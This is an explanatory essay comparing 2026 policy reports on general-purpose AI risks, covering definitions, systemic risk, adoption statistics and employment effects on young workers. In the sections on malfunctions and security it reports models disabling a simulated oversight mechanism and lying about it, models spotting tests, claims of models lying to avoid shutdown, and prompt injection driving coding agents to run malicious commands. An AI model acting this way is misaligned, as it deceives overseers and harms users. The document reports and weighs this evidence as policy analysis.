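# Societal risks of general-purpose AI in policy reports: work, the economy, safety, regulation and the unpredictability of complex systems

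## What general-purpose AI is and what official reports mean by its risks

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) means AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images, writing computer code or operating a web browser. A chess program or a junk-mail filter, by contrast, does one thing. Since ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public in late 2022, governments and international bodies have published a series of reports on its risks to society. The reports list many of the same risks: lost jobs, economic instability, unsafe systems, rules that lag behind the technology, and a growing reliance on AI that makes other systems harder to predict and control.

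The *International AI Safety Report*, one of the broadest of these reports, grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its glossary defines most of the terms used in the debate, but European law defines one central term, "systemic risk", differently.

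### Models, systems and agents

Traditional software follows instructions written by a programmer. If a bank's program rejects loan applicants below a certain income, a programmer wrote that rule, and another can find and change it. Developers of general-purpose AI instead use deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, the network produces an output, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error in that output, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. In an image model, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces without a programmer describing what a face looks like.

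The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model a broad base of information. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by having people rate its outputs and rewarding it for the kind they prefer. Developers then combine the model with other components into a system that people can use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. These other components can make the same model more or less dangerous, since a filter may block a harmful request and a web connection may create new risks.

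Because the model's abilities are stored in its weights, nobody can look up the rule behind a bad answer, and even developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it, and many others build their products on those companies' models. A fault in one popular model can therefore appear in many products at once.

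An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal, with little human supervision. Software around the model gives it memory, a browser or control of a computer, and lets it plan a step, take it, look at the result and choose the next. A chatbot asked for a cheap flight replies with text, which the traveller can check before buying anything. An agent may search the airlines' sites, fill in the form and pay, so it may have bought the wrong ticket before the traveller spots a mistake. Bengio and colleagues rate agents as a heightened reliability risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

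### Risk and uncertainty

The same glossary defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose a factory runs 1,000 pumps of one type, and over ten years about 20 have failed each year, at a cost of $5,000 per failure. The chance that a given pump fails next year is about 2%, and the factory's expected loss for the year is 20 × $5,000, or $100,000. The manager can compare that loss with the price of better pumps.

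Suppose a minister asks how many more cyberattacks the country will suffer because criminals have AI. Tests can show that a model helps with certain hacking tasks. To estimate the number of attacks, the minister would also need to know how many criminals will use the model, how much of their work it speeds up, and how much the same tools help defenders. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) use much the same question to distinguish risk from uncertainty, meaning that nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood, the severity or both. They wrote in their own names on the AI policy blog of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries.

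Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The 77% measures the agent's ability, so no one can multiply it by a cost to get an expected loss, as the factory manager could with the 2%. Ten years of records would not make that calculation possible either, because the models keep changing.

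A government has to decide even when it is uncertain, since waiting is also a decision. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé point to a guide that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. It advises governments to work on what they can see even when the odds are unknown, by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the ability to change course. This seems sensible, but without some estimate of probability, a finance ministry has no obvious way to tell how much protection is worth buying.

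### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

As an example of the problems to work on, suppose a criminal group uses a general-purpose model to write convincing emails to hospital staff, steals a password, and locks the hospital's records until the hospital pays a ransom.

The hazard is the event or activity that could cause harm, in this case the group's AI-assisted attack. Exposure means the people and things the hazard could affect, such as the patients, records and operating schedules that depend on the hospital's network. A clinic that keeps everything on paper faces the same criminals but has no electronic records for them to lock. Vulnerability is whatever makes harm more likely or worse for those who are exposed, such as old software, staff who haven't been trained to spot false emails, or the lack of a backup. An attack can do much less harm to a hospital that can restore its records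 overnight than to an equally exposed one that needs a month.

"Vulnerability" and "exposure" also have narrower uses. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, a vulnerability is a flaw that a malicious actor could exploit. The missing backup fits that definition poorly, because it prolongs the damage but doesn't let anyone in. When economists describe a job's "exposure" to AI, they mean the degree to which AI could perform or assist with its tasks, not whether the job will disappear.

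The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), divides the same kind of case differently. Its headings for an AI-assisted cyberattack are threat, vulnerability and consequences. The threat is existing malicious intent combined with new capability. Vulnerability covers both people who fall for tailored deception and society's dependence on digital systems, so it includes part of what others call exposure. The consequences include small incidents that cascade through connected systems and disrupt critical infrastructure.

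*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six risks, including cyber offence. For the hospital, the path might run from a false email to a stolen password, locked records, cancelled operations and injured patients. Each step is a place to intervene. Even without knowing how many attacks to expect, the hospital can add a second login check, which can make the stolen password useless, and keep a backup, which can shorten the time without records.

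### Complex systems

A path is a useful description when one step leads to the next and the effects stay contained. Effects spread in a complex system because its behaviour depends on interactions among many parts, and nobody can work out that behaviour by studying each part separately.

A much simplified electricity grid shows the difference. Suppose three identical lines carry power to a city. Each can carry 100 megawatts, and a safety switch cuts off any line that exceeds this limit. If the city draws 180 megawatts, each line carries 60. When a tree brings one line down, the other two carry 90 each and the city keeps its power. If the city draws 210 megawatts, each line carries 70, still well within its limit. But if a tree brings one line down, the load on the other two rises to 105 each, so their safety switches cut them off and the city loses power.

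Every part in the second case worked as designed, including the switches, which protected their lines. An inspector who tested each line and switch separately would have passed them all, because the danger lay in how the lines share the load. The outcome also changes abruptly. Losing one line does no harm when the load is below 200 megawatts, but just above that the whole supply fails. On a real grid, such a sequence can run faster than operators can respond, which engineers call tight coupling.

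The effects of the hospital attack can spread in a similar way. A hospital with locked records sends its ambulances to neighbouring hospitals, and one that was coping well may then have to turn patients away, though no criminal touched its network. Safety engineers have methods for this kind of problem, including systems-theoretic process analysis, which Bengio and colleagues list. It looks for accidents that arise from interactions between parts, people and surroundings, as well as from broken components.

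### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

In finance, "systemic risk" usually means the danger that connected failures will cause a whole financial system to collapse, which is similar to the grid example. Official documents on AI use the term in two other ways.

Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks broadly, as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. Their glossary narrows this to risks that come from changes in behaviour, organisations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities".

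The second is a legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, quoted in full in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024). It covers a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach, or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on the model.

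So the EU definition starts from what the models can do, while the glossary sets exactly that aside. The same case can land on opposite sides:

| Case | Broad sense (Bengio and colleagues) | EU sense (definition and examples in Uuk and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Many employers replace junior staff with AI | Systemic | Hard to fit |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Malicious use | Systemic |
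| Criminals use AI to attack hospitals on a large scale | Malicious use | Systemic |
| An AI system escapes its operators' control | Malfunction | Systemic |

Job losses are difficult to describe as a harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. Suppose thousands of firms stop hiring trainees because AI now drafts the documents that trainees used to draft. The harm comes from thousands of separate decisions by employers, and many of those firms could do this drafting with a cheap or older model. Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. It does not mention employment, and the nearest phrase is "economic security".

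The EU definition could also be read to include large impacts on the labour market, since the recital's list is open-ended and "society as a whole" is a wide phrase. Uuk and colleagues adopt the definition and count such impacts as systemic, under "Economy", one of 13 categories they drew from a review of 86 documents. But their review is rather weak support for a legal argument, because they were recording how academic authors describe systemic risks without judging the claims, and they read the definition loosely as covering large-scale societal risks in general.

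The definition of systemic risk affects who has to act. The AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks as the EU defines them. If job losses fall outside that definition, they remain a matter for employers, labour ministries, schools and benefit systems, however large they become.

### How widely people and firms use AI

Risks in the broad sense grow as more people and firms use the technology. According to the OECD (2026), 20.2% of firms in member countries with available data used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023. The 2025 share was 52.0% among large firms and 17.4% among small ones. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports that the OECD expects this gap to persist to 2030 without targeted support.

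Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The surveys differ in their countries, samples and questions, and a company where a few people consult a chatbot could plausibly count as using AI in one survey but not in another. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

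The figures for individuals vary just as much. In 2025, 36.8% of people in OECD countries used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, according to OECD data published by ITIF (2026), an American think tank. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the OECD's AI team instead estimated monthly visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites in 37 countries. The share of the population visiting them rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. This method misses people who use only the phone apps and the use of AI inside other products.

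The newest figures come from an OECD survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. Between 60% and 75% of adults in most OECD and G20 countries now use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it daily for work, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026), which cites the OECD's December 2026 Economic Outlook. The increase from 36.8% probably reflects a different survey question as well as real growth.

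For employment, the low figure for daily use at work matters more than the high figure for occasional use, because a firm can hardly replace staff with a tool it barely uses. The gap between large and small firms matters for the risks of relying on AI, because a failure at a large bank or hospital group affects more people than one at a small shop. For cyberattacks, the hazard comes from attackers' use of AI, so even a hospital that has never bought an AI product can receive a false email written with AI.

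## Two world reports of 2026 and the risks they list

Official reports listed risks from AI before ChatGPT existed. In February 2016 James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, presented the *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* to the Senate. Its one paragraph on AI listed cyberattacks, advances in foreign weapons and intelligence systems, accidents and liability for them, and unemployment. It added that false data and unexpected behaviour by algorithms had already caused large swings in the stock market, because so much trading was automated. The paragraph did not estimate how likely these risks were.

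Ten years later, two international groups of experts published much longer lists of risks. Bengio and colleagues released the second *International AI Safety Report* on 3 February 2026, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July.

### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit initiated the report, and the British government's AI Security Institute runs its secretariat together with Mila. A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a combined draft then went to nominees of governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and companies. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which develop systems that the report assesses.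 Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text. They make no policy recommendations and state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

The published list of nominators contains 29 countries, including China, along with the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not on the list, and Bengio and colleagues give no reason. The report still draws on American expertise, since several writers and senior advisers work at American universities and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. The lack of a US government nominee probably matters more for the report's political weight than for its science.

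The second edition covers less ground than the first, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Bengio and colleagues dropped these to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that a careful review is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, cover the broader effects. The new edition also omits the 2025 section on market concentration and single points of failure, the danger that many organisations depend on the same few AI providers.

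This way of choosing can include a risk partly because little is known about it, yet it leaves out bias, which researchers have measured for years. Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk does not mean that it is likely or severe, or that governments should act on it. Their list of eight risks is therefore not a ranking.

### Malicious use

Four of the eight risks involve people deliberately using AI to do harm: crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

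Criminals use AI-generated content, but nobody knows how often. Scammers clone the voice of an executive or a relative and ask for money. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Much of the other evidence comes from databases of reported incidents. The OECD's database shows a steep rise since 2021, but growing press attention could explain part of the rise. Fraud victims also often keep quiet out of embarrassment, which would make the count too low.

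The evidence on manipulation is much stronger from the laboratory than from ordinary life. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement before and after reading a text or talking with a model. Bengio and colleagues report a study of almost 77,000 people in which conversations with AI shifted views on policy issues by 12 percentage points. In another study that used trivia questions, people changed their beliefs by 17 points after talking with AI and by 9 after talking with another person.

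Outside an experiment, however, a propagandist has to reach people who have not agreed to pay attention and who will also hear from the other side. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. The true share may be higher, since tools for detecting AI content are unreliable, but the figure gives little support to the idea that AI propaganda is already widespread.

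One AI agent's 77% success rate at finding software vulnerabilities comes from a competition whose organisers had planted them in real software and so knew how many there were. No such rate can be calculated for ordinary software, where the total is unknown. Bengio and colleagues also cite a developer's report of November 2025 that attackers had used its models for 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. They found no report of general-purpose AI carrying out a real attack from start to finish, which they attribute to models losing track during long sequences of steps. They leave open whether AI has made attacks more frequent, because better detection would also raise the number of recorded attacks.

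The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is indirect, partly for legal reasons. Researchers who studied whether AI helps a novice make a weapon could break national security laws or treaties banning such weapons. Instead, they use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that a model without safeguards helped substantially. Bengio and colleagues also report that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

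A weapon-maker needs more than good advice, and some experts think most novices would still fail to get the equipment and regulated materials or to do the practical work. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. That was a reasonable precaution, but it is much weaker evidence of the risk than a demonstration that the models do help.

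### Malfunctions

AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intends. Bengio and colleagues divide these malfunctions into ordinary unreliability and loss of control, and the evidence for the two differs greatly.

The unreliability of general-purpose AI is well documented. Chatbots have supplied lawyers with court decisions that do not exist, and in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Newer models make many kinds of errors less often, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of methods makes them reliable enough for critical uses. Researchers know less about how reliable agents are, because there is no standard way to test them.

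The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day and 2% of them, or 20,000, are wrong. If the error rate then halves while use grows fourfold, the model gives 40,000 wrong answers a day.

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions: a system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the access to do harm. For example, a system with permission to rent computing power and run its own code has more ways to spread than a customer-service chatbot.

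A harmful tendency can arise by accident. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location instead of to the coin, and during training both goals led to the same behavior.

Other laboratory results are more worrying. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done, although the instruction practically encouraged this behaviour. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Still, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control.

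They report that experts disagree widely about future systems. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The laboratory results cannot settle this, because they show that a behaviour can occur under chosen conditions but give little evidence of how often it would occur in use.

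### Systemic risks

The last two risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, the ability to form one's own judgements and act on them. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. On autonomy, they found growing evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

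They also examine AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional relationships. Some have tens of millions of users. Several studies link heavy use to loneliness and less contact with other people, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or make no measurable difference. People who are already lonely may use companions more, so the link does not show whether heavy use or loneliness came first.

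The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs consistent with psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 490,000 people. Some people in any group of 700 million will be in a crisis in a given week, whether or not they use a chatbot. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to the number, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. Bengio and colleagues say such systematic studies are lacking.

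### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups and serve in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States, whereas the other report had no US nominee. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The report expresses a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

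The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its report in about three months and plans to consult outside experts more widely afterwards, whereas Bengio and colleagues put their drafts through outside review before publication. The panel's haste shows in places. For example, the executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter puts the figure at roughly 60%, starts from 1940, and limits the claim to the United States.

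The panel organised its findings under seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and environmental implications
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Several of these cover benefits as well as harms. In one field experiment in Türkiye, for example, school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but those who relied on it did worse in a later test. A tutoring system that gave hints reduced this harm. According to the UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the central warning is that current safeguards are not keeping pace with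 AI's capabilities. The next annual report is planned for May 2027.

#### The economic findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found good evidence that AI speeds up well-defined tasks, but could not say whether these gains will add up to a more productive economy. One explanation for the weak national figures so far is the "productivity J-curve". A firm that adopts AI must first organise its data, train its staff and change how it works. This costs money before it raises output, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises, like the letter J. The argument is plausible, and something similar happened when factories switched to electricity. But it also makes optimistic forecasts hard to refute for now, because weak figures would be expected at this stage whether or not AI eventually raises productivity.

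The forecasts that the panel collected are very far apart:

- Cautious estimates put AI's contribution to total factor productivity at under 1% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.
- Intermediate estimates have gross domestic product 5–7% higher over the same period.
- In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The share of income that goes to workers drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks.

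These three figures can't be compared directly, because the first measures productivity, the second measures output, and the third depends on a condition that may never hold. The panel also cites a large survey of economists and other forecasters, whose median forecast for the United States is 1.2% a year by 2030. In the main text this is AI's contribution to productivity growth, but in a footnote it is total productivity growth. The footnote's version would be a far more modest forecast of AI's effect, because it includes every other source of growth. A finance ministry should check the original survey before using the number.

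The panel calls the distribution of the gains the core unresolved question. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. At several steps in the supply chain, including the design of AI chips, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. Such firms can charge high prices even to businesses that do not sell AI. If income also shifts from wages to the owners of these firms, governments that rely on taxing wages will collect less when more people may need support.

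Most of the studies behind these findings cover rich countries, large firms and formal employment. The panel warns that policies based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

#### The security findings

AI agents are both a tool for attackers and a target. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that attackers made widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, which is the highest rate and not the average.

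The panel uses stronger language about loss of control than Bengio and colleagues did in February. It says deception by AI systems is "increasingly observed in practice", whereas Bengio and colleagues found rudimentary forms in particular laboratory settings and no consistent pattern in deployed systems. New evidence could justify the change, but the panel's source for models lying and cheating to avoid a shutdown is a 2024 survey, which predates the February report. The earlier, more cautious wording seems better supported on this point.

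The same domain includes environmental damage. The panel finds that AI's energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions and electronic waste are growing, but that nobody measures them in a standard way from mining to hardware disposal.

### What has changed since December 2025

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. They reported that GPT-5 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By the time of the UN report, the best score on the test's main tiers was 88%. They also reported that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months. The chart that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published in July shows a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024. Over a year, the tasks become 3.3 times as long at the slower rate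 and about six times as long at the faster rate.

The largest change is in cybersecurity. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known flaws in real programs, the best 2026 models succeeded in 83.1% of tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work but did not release it to the public.

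Many of these claims come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its model is powerful. The figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, are more persuasive because its own developers thought each flaw was worth fixing. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 after it began to use advanced models. But a criminal with the model could have found the same flaws first.

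In July 2026, after both reports had appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. That makes it hard to maintain the February finding that no one had reported an attack carried out entirely by AI.

Statements about what AI cannot do seem to go out of date fastest. The gaps in fraud statistics, the disagreement among economists and the lack of long-term studies on AI companions all remained in July.

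### Four lists side by side

Two older lists help show how much a list depends on who draws it up and for what purpose. The OECD's *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives* (2024) presents ten priority risks chosen with a group of experts. Uuk and colleagues, also in 2024, listed 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

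| Risk | Bengio and colleagues | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | OECD, 2024 | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Own section | Under security | Own item | Under security |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | Mainly as an evidence gap | No separate item | Under warfare |
| False content and manipulation | Two sections | Under information and democracy | Own item | Under information and democracy |
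| Loss of control | Own section | Under security | As a failure to align AI with human values | Under control |
| Lost jobs | Own section | Under economy | Closest item is inequality and poverty | Under economy |
| Privacy | Dropped in 2026 | Under human rights | Own item | Under fundamental rights |
| Discrimination | Dropped in 2026 | Under human rights | No separate item | Own category |
| Environmental damage | Dropped in 2026 | Under security and environment | No separate item | Own category |
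| Concentration of power | No section | In several domains | Own item | Own category |
| Accidents in critical systems | Under reliability | Mainly as attacks | Own item | No separate category |
| Rules that lag behind | As a challenge for policymakers | Under governance | Own item | Under governance |
| Financial instability | No section | No finding | No separate item | Under economy |

All four lists cover cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control in some form, and all at least touch on work. The lists are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Bengio led the February 2026 report and co-chairs the panel behind the other 2026 report. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the February report, which the panel cites repeatedly. Uuk and colleagues drew on academic authors, who read one another's work.

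Many of the gaps come from mandates. The UN panel does not cover military AI because the General Assembly limited it to non-military matters. Uuk and colleagues had no such limit and include a category for warfare. Bengio and colleagues left out AI's electricity use and privacy violations because they decided to leave these subjects to others. A missing category is therefore not evidence that a risk is small.

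Some differences come from where an author places a problem in a chain of causes. The OECD lists races between developers as a risk, whereas Bengio and colleagues treat competition as a condition that makes other risks harder to manage. Suppose a company skips a test to release a product before a rival, and the product then exposes patients' records. This could count as a harmful race on the OECD's list, a malfunction for Bengio and colleagues, and a violation of the right to privacy for the UN panel, so adding up the categories could count the same leak three times.

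Financial instability is the most surprising gap in the two 2026 reports. Neither contains a finding on how AI might destabilise markets, although US intelligence officials mentioned automated trading in a single paragraph in 2016. Uuk and colleagues include financial instability in their economy category, and the UN panel names financial markets as a possible subject for a later brief. The 2026 reports also discuss chain reactions between connected systems only briefly, mostly as a possible result of several AI agents working together. Bengio and colleagues note that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way, but that evidence from deployed systems is limited.

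### Too much speculation, or too little alarm?

Some critics think lists like these give too much space to harms that may never happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that policies designed for a sudden superintelligence could themselves do harm. Both contributed to the February report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer, so its own contributors disagree. The report devotes eight pages to loss of control and five to the labour market, although AI already affects the work of millions of people and no loss of control on that scale has occurred.

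Bengio and colleagues can reply that they openly chose to study uncertain risks and left better-known harms to other bodies, and that preparation for a severe and irreversible event has to begin before there is proof. This is a fair defence of their report, but it is less helpful to a government that reads only that report and finds nothing on discrimination, which may already affect its citizens.

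Other critics think the lists greatly understate the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, it is absurd to list loss of control as one risk among eight, next to fake images. Even a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than any other risk on the list is likely to cause.

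The weak part of this calculation is the 1% probability, which no record of past cases supports. Experts' estimates range from negligible to very high, and a probability of one in a million would give 8,000 expected deaths instead of 80 million. Reviewing the published evidence cannot show which number is right, so Bengio and colleagues have good reason not to rank the risks. But unranked risks can still differ in size, and a government has to decide how much to spend on each.

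Some measures, such as independent testing, make sense on either view. The UN panel points out that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that there is no standard, independent assessment like the one for medicines. Independent testers could check the same model for both bad medical advice and attempts to disable oversight. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of more powerful AI, but that is much harder to justify to someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

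## Work: young people in jobs exposed to AI

The best-known number about AI and employment comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose economists estimated in 2024 that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries are exposed to AI. The economists thought that roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies could benefit, because AI would make the people in them more productive, so the 60% is not a forecast of job losses. Researchers have to look at employment records to find out whether people are losing jobs to AI. The clearest warning in those records so far concerns young Americans in office work.

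### How researchers score exposure

Most exposure scores start from a list of tasks. The American database O*NET lists the tasks in each occupation, such as preparing reports and advising clients for an accountant. In a widely used method published in 2024, Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors assessed whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, one half if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores.

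For example, if three of a job's ten tasks score 1, four score 0.5 and three score 0, the job's exposure is (3 + 2 + 0) ÷ 10, or 0.5. The score doesn't account for the software's price, whether the law requires a person's signature, or whether customers would buy more if the work became cheaper. A judge could have a high score, since much of the job is reading and writing, but few people would accept a verdict from a chatbot. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly notes that recent scores leave out how much is at stake in a task, although society may insist on human oversight where the stakes are very high.

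Whether a study finds a difference in unemployment can also depend on which exposure score it uses. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes how researchers at the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, compared unemployment among more and less exposed workers using five scores. Three showed no detectable difference, and two showed a small one of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

Another kind of score measures what people already do with AI. Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude by task, and by whether the user hands the task over to Claude or works on it with Claude. This is closer to real use, but it covers only one company's product.

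### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, linked such scores to records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. The three Stanford economists first published their results in August 2025 and updated them a year later. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. Unlike online profiles and job adverts, payroll records show who had a job, and the sample is large enough to compare people of different ages in the same occupation. However, the sample is not random, and ADP's clients in the study are larger than the average American firm, with few having fewer than ten employees.

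The economists divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 1,000 young workers in the more exposed occupations at the start, there were about 890 by June 2026. That is 19% fewer than the roughly 1,100 there would have been if their employment had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed occupations.

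Almost half of the much-quoted 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so the figure does not mean that the number of jobs fell by that much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% by the same measure. The headline figure in the first version of the study was 13%, but it was adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing it with 19% exaggerates the increase.

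Firms reduced the number of young people in exposed jobs mostly by hiring fewer of them. Young workers left or lost their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and the rate fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Layoffs may play some part elsewhere, since a study of unemployment claims in California found suggestive evidence that exposed workers with degrees were laid off at higher rates.

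Anthropic's usage data may help explain the fall in employment among young workers, which is concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. Where people mostly use it to support their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a language model can replace written knowledge more easily than knowledge that comes from practice. For example, the model has learned the same textbook rules as a new accountant, but an accountant with 20 years' experience may also know which client's figures need a second look.

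If this explanation is right, hiring fewer beginners could cause a shortage of experienced staff later, because people gain that experience by doing junior work. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately and can hope to recruit experienced staff trained by other firms. If most firms do the same, there will be too few experienced people to recruit.

### Why total employment kept growing

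In the same payroll sample, total employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. This growth is compatible with the fall among young workers because they are a small part of the workforce.

In a hypothetical workforce of one million, 100,000 people are aged 22 to 25, slightly more than their share in the sample. About 57,000 of them work in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Employment among them falls by 11%, or about 6,300 jobs, while employment among the other 43,000 grows by 10%, or 4,300 jobs. The age group loses about 2,000 jobs overall, while the whole workforce grows by 60,000.

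A labour ministry that watches only total employment would therefore miss the problem. The same figures do not support claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment in the United States.

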